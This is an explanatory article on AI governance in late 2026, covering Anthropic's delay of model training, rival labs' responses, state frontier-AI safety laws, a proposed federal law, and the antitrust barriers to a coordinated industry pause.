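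A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer. Days later, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

### How rivals responded

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and prove that their safeguards are good enough before passing each limit. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

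OpenAI argued that without shared rules, careful companies would be left behind, and said its own September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to one that didn't.

Less encouragingly, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models' abilities to self-improvement the day before Amodei's announcement. Less than a week has passed, so it is too early to tell whether any rival will follow Anthropic or use the delay to catch up.

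In July, more than 1,100 staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

### What the state laws require

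California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires a published framework, but it allows only 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both states' requirements apply to companies with at least about $500 million in annual revenue, as Lawfare notes.

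Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

None of these duties requires a company to pause. A developer can publish a framework that never commits it to stopping, and it can report an incident on time and continue training the same day.

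If a large developer's framework included a firm promise to pause, California could fine the developer up to $1 million under SB 53 for breaking it. But this also gives companies a reason to leave such promises out, and the fine is tiny compared with what delaying a model could cost. In a June essay, Amodei wrote that measures such as transparency laws were "not enough", though they had felt like all that was possible.

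The federal government has sometimes forced companies to suspend or delay models. In the summer, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models after officials examined its abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the government imposed these restrictions with few rules and little transparency. The restrictions applied to particular models that the companies had already built, so they did not set a common pace for training.

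Amodei's proposed federal law would go much further. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model, submit to outside testing and admit permanent evaluators. The government could block the training or use of a model if its safeguards were no longer adequate for its abilities. That would restore something like the promise Anthropic dropped in February and apply it to every developer.

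In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), Mowshowitz criticised a leaked draft bill from Anthropic, partly because it would have overridden so much state law. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Both positions would expose Anthropic to more regulation and liability, which counts against the suspicion that it wants a weak federal law to pre-empt stricter ones. But Anthropic already has evaluators and a short waiting period, so the law might still burden its rivals more.

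### The White House accord and antitrust law

The White House has also shown some interest in outside evaluators. According to Amodei, its Accord on Super Intelligence "advocated similar steps across the industry". By his description, the accord is a recommendation that companies could legally ignore. In September, President Trump agreed to share information about AI dangers with China, but said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

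Without a law, the developers could try to agree on a pace among themselves. Amodei wrote in September that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Anthropic has also asked for a "lawful" and verifiable way for developers to slow down together.

Antitrust law is the likely obstacle to a joint pause, and it also worried the cigarette makers when they offered to stop advertising on television together. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to train no new models for six months, their customers would wait longer for better products, and the companies would face less pressure to compete. A good motive might not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. It held that Congress, not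 the competitors, must decide whether competition is desirable.

Anthropic can lawfully delay its own model and hope that others follow, but offering to wait only if OpenAI does too is legally risky. Companies can more safely share information about security flaws or publish their test methods, though this does not stop them from racing. A law that set the same waiting period for everyone would remove the need for an agreement, as the ban on broadcast cigarette advertising did in 1970. Congress had not passed one by early December. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and reports that calls for restrictions are growing (*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026).
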